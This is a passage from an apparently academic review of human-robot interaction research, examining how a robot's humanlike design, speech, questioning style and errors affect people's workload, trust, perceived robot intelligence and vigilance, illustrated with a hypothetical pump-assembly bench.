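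If the effect is real, it is encouraging for supervision, because people who heard the explanation didn't take significantly longer to report errors. Participants in both groups were generally fast and accurate. In the pump bench example, this would mean that workers had more attention for the screws and still caught the crooked seals. But the robot in the experiment was easy to keep track of, because it took a minute to cross a map one metre wide. A worker at the bench may have only a second or two to see a crooked seal, so paying less attention to the robot might cause them to miss errors.

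The explanation might also have worked without making the robot seem more intelligent. People learned from it why certain squares mattered, which might have made the squares easier to remember. It also implied that the robot would usually avoid those squares, but the robot entered one of them in two out of every three runs, so the explanation probably gave people too favourable an impression of the robot. People who had heard it were more likely to call the robot's errors malfunctions, presumably because they knew the robot was meant to avoid those squares.

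The explanation had no clear effect on ratings of trust or on whether people felt that the robot's need for attention had kept them from the game. The researchers take this as a sign that questionnaires miss subtle changes in trust. But people's trust may not have changed, and they may just have had a better idea of when to look. Participants didn't fill in a workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, so it isn't clear whether they found the supervision easier.

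### Humanlike appearance and responsibility

People might also check a robot less when it looks human because they feel that it shares responsibility for the work, even if they don't expect it to make fewer errors. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, tested part of this idea with 292 students, who each collected parts from drawers with a partner called Chip. Chip knew where everything was and carried the bins, while the student read out the list and picked up the parts.

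Chip was a man in one version of the experiment, a robot with a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap in another, and the same robot in a silver metal box in the third. The man who played the human Chip also controlled the robot from the next room and spoke for it, using the same script each time. The instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

Students felt less responsible for the task with the humanlike robot than with the machine-like one (4.64 versus 5.02 on a seven-point scale). They also gave the humanlike robot more credit for successes, but not significantly more blame for errors. They felt most responsible, at 5.24, when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. Calling either robot a supervisor didn't significantly reduce students' sense of responsibility, but they blamed the robot more for errors.

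Hinds and colleagues recommend machine-like robots where the robot may be unreliable or people need to feel responsible, and humanlike ones only where complacency is not a major concern. This seems sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that people became complacent. The researchers measured reliance by whether students consulted Chip when something was wrong with the order, such as too few connectors of the right colour. Students consulted the humanlike robot slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant. Asking a partner for advice also differs from failing to check its work, and can be a way of checking it.

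Felt responsibility barely correlated with reliance (−0.06). A pump assembler could likewise feel less responsible for the seals and still inspect them as often as before. The experiment measured neither load nor monitoring, so the idea that people who feel less responsible make fewer checks remains a guess.

The difference in appearance was also modest. In a pilot test, people rated the robot with the face and clothes at 3.69 out of 7 for human likeness and the metal one at 2.90. Both robots rolled on wheels and spoke with a man's voice. Reliance was close to its maximum with both, which left little room for a difference. A silent industrial arm would probably contrast more strongly with a humanlike robot than the metal version of Chip did.

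A humanlike design may affect trust in industrial robots less than the experience of working with them does. *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots* describes an experiment in which 65 people worked with either a mechanical or a humanlike cobot in a virtual assembly game. Both groups came to trust the cobot more and to see it as more reliable, functional and helpful. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two designs, perhaps because people judged both cobots mainly by how they worked. The results concern trust and impressions of the cobot, so they don't show whether the humanlike design affected load or monitoring.

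### Speech and perceived capability

A voice can make a robot seem better at tasks that don't involve talking. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 186 people online videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while a man washed dishes nearby. Depending on the video, the robot stayed silent, warned the man before moving backwards, chatted with him about basketball, or both warned him and chatted. In half of the videos, it dropped the meal.

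People then rated how capable the robot was of 14 physical tasks, such as doing laundry and taking out the trash. Robots that spoke scored 4.74 out of 7 on average and silent ones 4.35, even though speech doesn't help with physical tasks. Success made a bigger difference, with robots that delivered the meal scoring 5.30 and those that dropped it 4.04.

The type of speech also mattered. When the robot succeeded, it seemed more capable if it had only chatted than if it had only given warnings (5.59 versus 5.18), but the order reversed when it dropped the meal (3.93 versus 4.14). Participants' comments suggest that the chat raised their expectations, while the warnings made the robot's limits more obvious. As with the banner-hanging robot, higher expectations left people more disappointed when the robot failed.

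In another experiment, Cha and colleagues doubled the robot's speed, and perceived capability rose only slightly. People noticed the increase, but some said it was unrelated to what else the robot could do. A real improvement can therefore affect people's impression of a robot less than a little conversation does.

These results support the idea that speech makes a robot seem more capable, but not the later steps in the argument. The participants watched short videos at home, didn't have to step in when the robot failed, and answered no questions about their own effort. They rated whether the robot could do laundry, not how often it would damage the clothes. A worker could similarly believe that a talking robot arm can recognise a bad seal without believing that it always does.

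### Where people look when a robot has a face

Eye tracking could show whether a humanlike face causes workers to look at a robot's work less often. The closest eye-tracking experiments instead test whether a robot's eyes help people predict where it will move. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (2023), for example, compared four types of robot eyes for this purpose. In Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's cobot experiments, such eyes drew people's gaze away from the arm.

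Those eyes turned toward the robot's next target, so people had a good reason to look at them. A face that only smiled or blinked would give no such reason, but it could still attract attention because it moves and stands out. A friendly face might therefore reduce inspections even if it doesn't change anybody's opinion of the robot, because a worker who glances up from a screw looks at the face instead of the seal.

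To detect this, a researcher would have to switch the face on for only some workers and record looks at the face, the arm and the fixture separately. With a camera that recorded only whether the worker's head was turned toward the robot, the researcher would count every look at the face as a check.

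## Experiments that measure perceived intelligence and load together

Some researchers measure both how intelligent a robot seems and how much load people report, so they can check whether the two change together. If perceived intelligence reduces load, people should report more load when the same robot seems less intelligent. If load changes while perceived intelligence stays the same, something else must have changed it. Most of these experiments use robots that talk to the person they work with.

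### Questions the robot doesn't need answered

Much of the evidence comes from research on performative autonomy, in which a robot acts less autonomous than it is. At the pump bench, the arm might already have determined that the red seal comes next but ask "Red seal or black seal?" so that the worker looks up and thinks about the order. Roy and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy in what a robot says. At the highest level it acts without comment, and at the lowest it asks an open question about which option to choose. In between, it might announce a decision, suggest one, or ask for a yes or no.

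Such questions might add to the person's load, but Roy and colleagues expected that a robot could avoid this by asking only about important decisions.

In the first experiment, 264 people supervised a simulated robot online for eight minutes as it moved cargo around a space station. Every 80 seconds, the robot found that one of three storage berths was blocked. Depending on the group, it silently chose another berth, proposed one for a yes or no, or asked an open question. Participants also watched a series of numbers and typed the current number, the one before it, or the one before that. Every 100 seconds, the researchers hid the screen and asked which berth was blocked.

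People answered correctly 62% of the time when the robot asked open questions, 60% when it asked yes/no questions and 44% when it stayed silent. Guessing would give 33%. They also rated their load from 1 to 5 every 50 seconds, and these ratings were about the same whether or not the robot asked questions.

Roy and colleagues used Bayes factors to assess these results. A Bayes factor compares how likely the data are if an effect exists with how likely they are if it doesn't. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely with the effect, a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as likely without it, and a factor near 1 means they don't clearly favor either possibility.

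The Bayes factor for an effect of questions on load was 0.04, meaning the data were about 25 times as likely if questions had no effect as if they had one. The average load rating rose from 2.6 with the easiest number task to 3.9 with the hardest, so the scale could detect changes in load.

The questions may have improved awareness just by drawing attention to the blocked berth, which the silent robot never mentioned. A robot that announced its decision might have done as well as one that asked. Roy and colleagues didn't compare the two, but they recommend doing so in later work.

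In the second experiment, 318 people did the same task with a faulty robot. It sometimes misjudged which berth was blocked, and it chose the wrong place for the cargo in at least three of five cases. Questions now helped only when the number task was hardest, where people were right about the blocked berth 57% of the time with open questions and 38% with either yes/no questions or silence. With the easiest number task, they were right 59% of the time with a silent robot, 53% with open questions and 34% with yes/no questions, about the same as guessing.

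Yes/no questions also led to worse decisions. People answered 54% of them correctly, compared with 78% of open questions, and took almost twice as long to respond (15.9 seconds instead of 8.7). Roy and colleagues suggest that to answer a yes/no question, people had to work out the best option, compare it with the robot's proposal and, if the proposal was wrong, reject it and choose another. With an open question, they only had to work out the best option and choose it.

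Reported load still didn't change, even though yes/no questions took people seven seconds longer to answer. The questions may have taken effort that people didn't notice, or a single five-point rating may have been too crude to detect it. At the pump bench, a worker might say that the arm's questions are no trouble while losing several seconds to each one.

### The resource game

Neither of these experiments measured perceived intelligence. *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency*, by Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, measured it with the Godspeed scale and measured workload with the NASA-TLX. The game, the 76 participants and the autonomy ratings match those in the study that introduced the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, so the two papers seem to describe the same experiment.

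Participants had to clear 20 stations on a grid by spending coloured resources, which a small robot collected one colour at a time. Every 50 seconds, the robot sent an open question, a yes/no question or an announcement about what to collect next. The researchers delayed communication by a total of 0, 15 or 30 seconds to imitate work with a robot on or beyond the moon. Each person played three games and experienced each type of message and each delay once. The researchers excluded 39 of the 115 participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

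| Condition | Load (NASA-TLX) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 46.4 | 3.55 | 5.15 |
| Yes/no questions | 45.0 | 3.69 | 5.22 |
| Announcements | 40.9 | 3.60 | 5.04 |
| No delay | 41.7 | 3.70 | 5.31 |
| 15-second delay | 44.8 | 3.73 | 5.22 |
| 30-second delay | 45.7 | 3.41 | 4.89 |

Questioning style changed load but not perceived intelligence. The Bayes factor was 5.3 for an effect on load and 0.15 for an effect on perceived intelligence, so the intelligence ratings were almost seven times as likely if style had no effect as if it had one. Sousa Silva and colleagues had instead expected questions to make the robot seem less intelligent and less trustworthy without adding to the load.

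Delay had the reverse pattern, lowering perceived intelligence (a factor of 20) but having no clear effect on load (0.11). People rated the robot less intelligent with the longest delay even though the researchers had reminded them before each game that delays weren't the robot's fault. A pump assembler might similarly think a robot arm is less intelligent when a slow conveyor keeps making it stop.

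Questions didn't improve awareness in this game. People remembered which resource was most plentiful about 88% of the time with every style. Sousa Silva and colleagues point out that their robot sent messages more often than the one on the simulated space station and that all the important information was always visible. Another possible reason is that their most autonomous robot announced its decisions instead of staying silent. If people mainly need to hear what the robot is doing, an announcement could keep them as aware as a question does.

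### How strongly the game counts against the claim

Load was 5.5 points lower with the robot's announcements than with open questions, but perceived intelligence was only 0.05 points higher. If announcements reduced load only by making the robot seem more intelligent, each extra point of perceived intelligence would have to reduce load by about 110 points on a 100-point scale. The true difference in perceived intelligence could be larger, but it is probably not much more than 0.3. Even then, each point would have to reduce load by about 18 points.

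A more obvious explanation is that answering questions takes effort. People only had to listen to the announcements, but the open questions required them to compare several colors and choose one. The experiment therefore shows that a robot's behavior can change load without changing how intelligent it seems. It doesn't rule out a separate effect of perceived intelligence, because the effort of answering could easily hide a small one.

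The delays provide a more direct test, because they did change perceived intelligence. Perceived intelligence was 0.32 points lower with the 30-second delay than with the 15-second delay, with a Bayes factor of 41 in favour of a difference. Load rose by less than one point, and the data were about five times as likely if load had not changed as if it had. The comparison between no delay and the longest delay is less clear. Load was four points higher with the longest delay, as expected if perceived intelligence reduces load, but the data were still more likely if there was no difference, by a factor of less than three.

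Delay could also have affected load in other ways, since waiting for the robot might frustrate people but also gives them time to plan their next move. These effects could have hidden a modest effect of perceived intelligence. So the game is good evidence that load doesn't closely follow perceived intelligence, but weaker evidence against a loose link between them.

The averages for each combination of style and delay also form a less clear pattern than the overall results. Each cell below gives load first, then perceived intelligence.

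| Delay | Open questions | Yes/no questions | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 and 3.50 | 38.7 and 4.10 | 44.2 and 3.50 |
| 15 seconds | 46.7 and 3.70 | 46.4 and 3.62 | 41.3 and 3.89 |
| 30 seconds | 50.2 and 3.46 | 49.9 and 3.35 | 37.1 and 3.42 |

Announcements reduced load only when there was a delay. Sousa Silva and colleagues suggest that long delays made the questions overwhelming, and that announcements left people more time for the rest of the game. Without a delay, as at a workbench, people reported the most load with announcements and the least with yes/no questions. Yes/no questions also made the robot seem most intelligent in that condition, as expected if perceived intelligence reduces load.

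Across all nine cells, load tends to be lower where perceived intelligence is higher, with a correlation of about −0.45. But with only nine averages, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance roughly one time in five. Each cell also contains only about 25 people, and at each delay a different group experienced each style, so differences between the groups could look like effects of style.

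The researchers have published their data, so someone could check whether individual participants reported less load in the games where they found the robot more intelligent. This would use more of the data than comparing nine averages, although it wouldn't show which rating influenced the other.

The game also differs from supervising a robot at a bench. The robot was in the same building, but participants thought it was somewhere remote and saw it only on a monitor. It always had the correct information about which resource to collect, so people had little or nothing to check, as in the sham-AI experiments.

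### Other versions of the game

An earlier experiment with almost the same game found no effect of questions on load. *Worth the Wait*, by Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues, analysed data from 60 people and used the same three styles, with delays that also totalled 0, 15 or 30 seconds. The Bayes factor for an effect of style on load was 0.10, so the data were about ten times more likely if style made no difference than if it did.

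In the later paper, the researchers suggest that their earlier experiment missed the effect because they had left out the weights of the NASA-TLX. They had also used only five of its six scales, omitting physical demand. But the later result could be due to chance, since a Bayes factor of 5 is only moderate evidence. Multiplying the two experiments' Bayes factors gives about 0.5, which leaves the question open, though this is a crude way to combine them because the measures differed.

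This weakens part of the argument against a tight link between load and perceived intelligence. If questioning style doesn't really affect load, it changed neither of them, and the comparison between styles provides little evidence about how the two are related. The comparison between delays isn't affected.

The earlier experiment also shows that people don't necessarily want the robot that seems most autonomous. Participants thought the robot depended on them more when it asked open questions than when it made announcements (4.0 versus 2.5 out of 5), but they also rated it as a better teammate (4.0 versus 3.2). Games took longer with open questions, averaging 547 seconds compared with 434 for announcements. Similarly, a worker could like a robot arm that asks for their opinion even if its questions put the production line behind schedule.

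Perceived autonomy may affect some impressions of a robot but not others. In an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues found that perceived autonomy changed how sincere people thought the robot was (*Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*). Sincerity is very different from competence, so this doesn't conflict with the stable intelligence ratings in the resource game.

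A much larger study did not find any benefit of performative autonomy. Roy and Williams (2024) had 404 people play a resource game with a robot that periodically spoke to them in ways meant to improve their awareness. They attribute the lack of an effect to their set-up, but the improvement from the first space-station experiment has still been hard to reproduce in other tasks.

Or perhaps the robot should ask questions only when they are likely to help. Williams's *Adaptive Model of Robot Performative Autonomy* describes a robot that predicts how aware its teammate is, works by itself while awareness is high, and asks questions when awareness is low. Bezerra, Smith and colleagues (2025) developed such a robot in *Collabor-Action! Evaluating an adaptive model of robot performative autonomy for human-robot collaboration*. They trained three learning algorithms on data from 120 people, then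 compared the best one with a simpler rule in a second experiment, also with 120 people.

Under the simpler rule, the robot asked open questions only when awareness and load were both fairly low, and it used its most autonomous style when either was at its highest level. This protects busy people from interruptions, but on the simulated space station, a faulty robot's open questions helped only busy people. If an arm misplaces seals without detecting the error, a rule like this could stop its questions when the worker most needs them.

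Communication style again made no difference to how intelligent the robot seemed. Bezerra and colleagues report Bayes factors of 0.085 for perceived intelligence and 0.13 for trust, so the data were about twelve and eight times as likely if style had no effect. Style did affect how long the game took. One participant preferred to let the robot do what it liked and "not be burdened", while another wanted the user to choose the colours. The researchers conclude that letting people set the robot's autonomy may work better than having the robot adapt to their awareness and load.

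### A robot that has the last word

*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) reports a US Army experiment that also used both the NASA-TLX and the Godspeed scales. While a simulated robot searched a building, 32 participants had to watch a simulated street and report pedestrians, armed people and suspicious vehicles. Whenever the robot detected somebody, it described the person and asked whether the description was right, and the participant confirmed or corrected it.

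For 15 participants, the exchange ended there (the "directive" style). For the other 17, the robot then reviewed the answer and said whether it agreed (the "nondirective" style). Each person did one session with light traffic and one with heavy traffic.

Reported load was similar with both styles, averaging 53.0 when the exchange ended with the person's answer and 51.6 when the robot replied with an evaluation of it. Perceived intelligence and trust didn't differ significantly either. However, Wright and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which robots seemed more intelligent when they conveyed more about their goals, reasoning and uncertainty.

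The robot's replies seemed to take up attention. In heavy traffic, people who received them took 6 seconds to identify an armed person, compared with 4 seconds for the other group. They also identified fewer pedestrians overall (59% versus 73%), although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Their blinks were longer, which Wright and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater load.

The researchers suggest that the replies gave people feedback on how they were doing, which made them feel more competent and hid the extra effort. This is plausible, but longer blinks can also mean that people are tired, and the groups were small. People who got no reply also reported more physical demand (19 versus 9), which is hard to explain by the robot's style because everybody sat at a desk. The groups may have differed by chance, and with so many comparisons some differences were likely anyway.

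Since neither perceived intelligence nor overall reported load changed, the experiment can't show whether one affects the other. But it suggests that a robot can distract people without seeming less intelligent and without people noticing the extra load. For example, if the pump arm replied "I agree" every time the worker confirmed a seal, the worker might find the replies pleasant but take longer to notice the next crooked seal.

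### Playing against more or less intelligent robots

In *Preliminary Interactions of Human-Robot Trust, Cognitive Load, and Robot Intelligence Levels*, Novitzky, Robinette and colleagues (2018) report a pilot in which a person played capture the flag on the water against robots of different intelligence levels. Participants then answered questions about how much they would trust each robot as a teammate. The researchers also explored heart rate as a rough measure of cognitive load, aiming to help designers reduce load and increase trust.

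Despite the paper's title, this design can't test whether perceived intelligence makes a robot easier to supervise. A more intelligent opponent should increase load because it is harder to beat, whereas the arm at the pump bench is there to help the person. The robots also differed in behavior, not only in how intelligent they seemed. Racing for a flag can itself raise people's heart rate.

### When load changes the impression

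If people who find a robot more intelligent also report less load, the lower load could be what makes the robot seem intelligent, because people may give it credit for an easy task. To test whether load affects impressions, researchers have to change the load and then ask people how intelligent the robot seems.

Trust rose with cognitive load in the pyramid-stacking task but fell with it in the pair-matching game. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction*, the pair-matching study, also varied how often the robot made errors, which may affect both trust and load.

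These opposite results would distort a study of the pump bench in different ways. If busy workers think more highly of the arm, high ratings will tend to occur with high load, which could hide a real reduction in load from perceived intelligence. If busy workers think less of the arm, low ratings will occur with high load even if perceived intelligence has no effect on load.

In *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz studied impressions other than trust, using a real robot arm across the table. Their 32 participants put a Lego brick on one of two trays, and the arm picked it up and put it back in front of them. Each person did this for two rounds of about a minute, one while memorising an eight-digit number and one without a number. After each round, they rated their load and how sociable, alive, purposeful and disturbing the arm seemed.

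When people had to remember a number, those who reported more load also tended to find the arm more sociable and more alive. There was no significant relationship when they had no number to remember. The researchers had expected load to make the arm seem more humanlike, based on earlier work with videos of humanoid robots. One explanation is that people think about others in social terms by default and need spare attention to remind themselves that a robot is only a machine.

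But these correlations don't show that the number changed anybody's impression. Showing that would require comparing the same people's ratings of the arm with and without the number, and Rais and colleagues report only the relationships within each condition. The correlations may arise because some people choose high numbers on every questionnaire. The relationship may also be similar with and without the number, because similar correlations can be significant in one condition and not in the other. The researchers tested several impressions against several measures of load, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance.

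A robot arm that seems sociable also doesn't necessarily seem intelligent. Of the four ratings, agency was probably the closest to perceived intelligence. It concerns whether the robot seems to have its own thoughts and intentions, and it wasn't related to load in either condition.

The Army experiment is a more direct comparison because each person rated the robot after both light and heavy traffic. Perceived intelligence and trust didn't change significantly, but the robot seemed less alive and less likeable after heavy traffic, the opposite of what Rais and colleagues expected. But doubling the traffic didn't significantly raise the overall NASA-TLX score, so the experiment may not have changed people's load enough to affect how intelligent the robot seemed. There is therefore some evidence that load affects trust, but little that it affects perceived intelligence.

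### Whether perceived intelligence explains a change in load

When a change to a robot reduces load, researchers can test whether perceived intelligence is a mediator, meaning that the change works at least partly by making the robot seem more intelligent. They first estimate how much the change raises perceived intelligence (a). They then estimate how much load changes with each point of perceived intelligence among people who worked with the same version of the robot (b). In the simplest case, the part of the effect that goes through perceived intelligence is:

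a × b

Suppose a new voice raises the pump arm's perceived intelligence by 0.5 points, and load is 4 points lower for each extra point of perceived intelligence. The voice would then reduce load by 2 points through perceived intelligence. If total load fell by 6 points, the other 4 would have to come from something else, such as hearing which seal is next.

None of the experiments discussed so far tests whether perceived intelligence reduces load when the robot is physically present. In the resource game and the Army experiment, researchers measured both, but participants saw the robot only on a screen. The motion-planner study used a real cobot but didn't compare load. The predictive eyes didn't clearly change workload or how capable of planning the cobot seemed, so there was no clear effect for a mediator to explain.

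A mediation test with these questionnaires still could not rule out reverse causation. Researchers can randomly assign which workers hear the arm's new voice, but not how intelligent each worker finds the arm. In both the resource game and the Army experiment, people rated their load and the robot's intelligence after finishing the task, so an easy round could have made the robot seem more intelligent.

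## Experiments in which the robot makes mistakes

In most of the experiments so far, the robot made few errors for people to catch, so the results can't show what workers miss when they rely on it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) counted the errors people missed in an inspection job much like checking seals, and recorded how thoroughly they searched.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

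Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other group was led to believe that a robot arm had inspected the boards first and put a red mark around each defect it found. The researchers had made the marks, and the arm only imitated an inspection. Everybody had watched it move a webcam over a tray of boards, and people could hear it behind a partition as they worked.

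The software blurred each image except for a small square that people moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people uncovered and how long they took. The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last one, so it caught 91 of 96 overall, or 94.8%. People worked for about 90 minutes and got no feedback during that time.

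Of the five defects the robot missed, people who worked alone found 4.2 on average and people who worked with the robot found 3.3. The robot group missed about twice as many even though both groups searched equally thoroughly, uncovering around 90% of each board. Both groups also sped up, from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Afterwards, both said they had put a lot of effort into the search, done a good job and felt responsible for the task.

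Cymek and colleagues had expected the robot group to search less. They cite an earlier experiment in which people double-checked chemical products after a colleague who made almost no errors, and checked less often over time. People in the robot group seem to have kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Similarly, airline pilots can look at the display that shows the autopilot's mode and not notice that the mode is wrong.

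If this explanation is right, the robot group made a worse trade-off than the worker in the checking model, who at least saves some time by looking less often. The robot group spent as much time as the others and caught fewer defects. They may have saved mental effort, but the experiment didn't measure it directly, and their own ratings don't show a reduction.

Other explanations are possible. The red marks may have drawn people's eyes to defects the robot had already found and away from the rest of the board. The robot group also had less practice. By the last block, people working alone had found dozens of defects, while the robot group had seen 240 images with no unmarked defects. The robot group may therefore have been worse at spotting defects, or may have stopped expecting unmarked ones.

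The marks could have had these effects even if people had thought they came from ordinary software. Cymek and colleagues didn't test this or ask how intelligent the robot seemed, so the experiment can't show whether a robot's apparent intelligence makes people less attentive. The evidence for the difference is also modest, because the reported p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. All the participants had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, so they may have known more than most factory workers about the risks of relying on automation.

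The robot still seems to have been useful. If people left its 19 correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 22 of the 24 defects in the last block. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment, or 19 per block. If the people with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the total would have been about 23. With a similar robot at the pump bench, a factory manager who looked only at the number of leaking pumps might be pleased and not notice that the inspector had become less careful.

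### When machines take over more of the task

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a claim that extends beyond inspection: the more of a task automation takes over, the better people and machine perform while it works, and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

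Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students doing simulated tasks. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it did more of a function, such as analysing information, or if it also took over a later one, such as deciding what to do.

The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if a measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it shows no overall trend.

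| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence on workload is the least consistent. More automation reduced reported workload in six experiments, made no difference in four and increased it in two. The average effect was not quite significant, even in a one-sided test (p = 0.056).

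Performance after a breakdown suffered most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The average correlation was then −0.90, although this figure seems to come from only two experiments. At the pump bench, a camera that highlights a doubtful seal leaves the decision to the worker. If an arm rejects the seal by itself instead, the worker may be less prepared to take over when the arm stops.

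These breakdowns also differ from the errors that matter most at the bench. In the experiments, the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, but nothing that obvious alerts a person to a crooked seal. The results for situation awareness are probably more relevant, because they include cases in which people did not notice that the machine had given them bad advice.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the ranking method is valid, but they don't explain why. One weakness, which the meta-analysis acknowledges, is that ranking results by significance ignores the size of the effects. A small experiment with a large effect can count as 0 because the difference isn't significant, while a large experiment with a trivial effect can count as 1.

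Jamieson and Skraaning mainly object that the results may not apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. With automation, performance under normal conditions improved in one of those four, got worse in one and stayed the same in two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss.

The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, later published their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Expert operators worked in a realistic nuclear plant simulator with a system that automated their procedures to different degrees. More automation didn't make them worse at handling faults, and their situation awareness improved.

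Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. A valve in the plant did, while the system that was supposed to help with such faults kept working. They also point out that:

- the measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what their current values were;
- only eight crews worked in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference;
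- the study didn't measure performance under normal conditions;
- the operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation.

The point about the valve seems right, so the nuclear study provides little evidence about what happens when people have to catch a machine's own errors. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis included few professionals, and they don't address the doubt about its ranking method. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), the critics stood by their sceptical conclusion.

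Placing seals is simpler than running a nuclear plant, so the laboratory experiments may be a reasonable guide to a worker's first day with a new robot arm. They are a poorer guide to the sixth month, when the worker may have learned which parts the arm tends to misplace.

### Supervising a car that drives itself

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, to compare this supervision with ordinary driving.

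Drivers' mental workload was about the same whether or not the car was partly driving itself. The average difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.08 to 0.15), so a large change is unlikely. But drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more when the car was partly driving itself, by about half a standard deviation. This was still true when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel.

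In these results, people monitored less without a corresponding drop in load, which counts against the last step from perceived intelligence to lower load. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers with too little to do look for something else to do. Drivers did more side tasks, such as using a phone, but this result came mainly from three groups in simulators. On real roads, the difference was small and not significant.

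In studies where drivers had a side task in both modes, they reported a load 0.58 standard deviations lower with partial automation than when they drove themselves. Without a side task, the difference was not significant. The pump assembler always has a second task, so the studies with side tasks are the closer comparison. They suggest that, for someone who is also assembling pumps, watching an arm place seals could feel easier than placing them by hand.

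Vasta and Biondi compared supervising a machine with doing its job, so their results don't show whether a machine that seems intelligent is easier to supervise than one that doesn't. They also found signs of publication bias in the workload results, so studies with no significant difference may be missing. Finally, they counted glances rather than missed hazards, and a driver who looks away on an empty road may be taking little risk.

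### Following a robot in a fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on over-trust in a physically present robot. A robot led people to a meeting room, and the researchers then simulated a fire with an alarm and artificial smoke in the hallway. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half had just seen it perform poorly.

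According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. With some people, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. With others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them that it had broken down.

Since everybody followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether its earlier mistakes reduced people's trust a little. Following it may also have been reasonable. In a smoky, unfamiliar building, people may have thought that an emergency robot knew about an exit they didn't, even if it had trouble finding meeting rooms. With only 26 people in the experiment, the true share of people who would follow it could be as low as about 87%.

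People behaved very differently in a simulation on a screen. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had online participants follow a robot that took a pointless figure-eight route around some office cubicles. When an emergency began, a crowd ran to the left while the robot pointed to the right. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation and no message from the robot, 12% of people had followed the robot and 78% the crowd. The new experiment added a message, with about 60 people for each version:

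| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Asked people to follow it | 22% |
| Added "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| Added "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Added "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The most persuasive message was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. The first two messages gave people no useful information, and the increase they produced wasn't significant. But the experiment shows that a robot can regain a good deal of influence after a mistake just by sounding well informed. If the pump arm announced that it had checked every seal, a worker might believe it even after finding a few crooked ones.

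The crowd probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments, since the people in the real building had no crowd to follow. The setting may matter too. Wagner (2021) argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that people in an emergency are tense and react to a robot without considering how well it performs, so researchers can't assume that simulations predict how people will behave.

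A larger experiment with real robots also found that most people follow them in an evacuation. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was a different study, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 people followed. But the published summary doesn't mention any earlier mistakes by the robot, so the result is evidence that people follow robots but not that they trust them too much.

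Wagner worked on all of these evacuation experiments, so they aren't independent. In the only other test he knew of that used a physical evacuation robot with people, about 12% of evacuees followed the robot, so being in the same room as a robot isn't enough to make everyone obey it.

The fire experiments also differ greatly from work at the pump bench. An evacuee makes one urgent decision with little information, while a worker makes hundreds of small decisions and can pick up a pump to look at the seal. None of the evacuation studies measured cognitive load or how often people checked a robot's work.

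### Why some people check less than others

In the circuit-board experiment, the number of missed defects varied more among people who worked with the robot than among those who worked alone (standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.9), so some people seem to have stayed attentive while others didn't. Researchers have asked people about their attitudes to automation to try to predict who becomes complacent.

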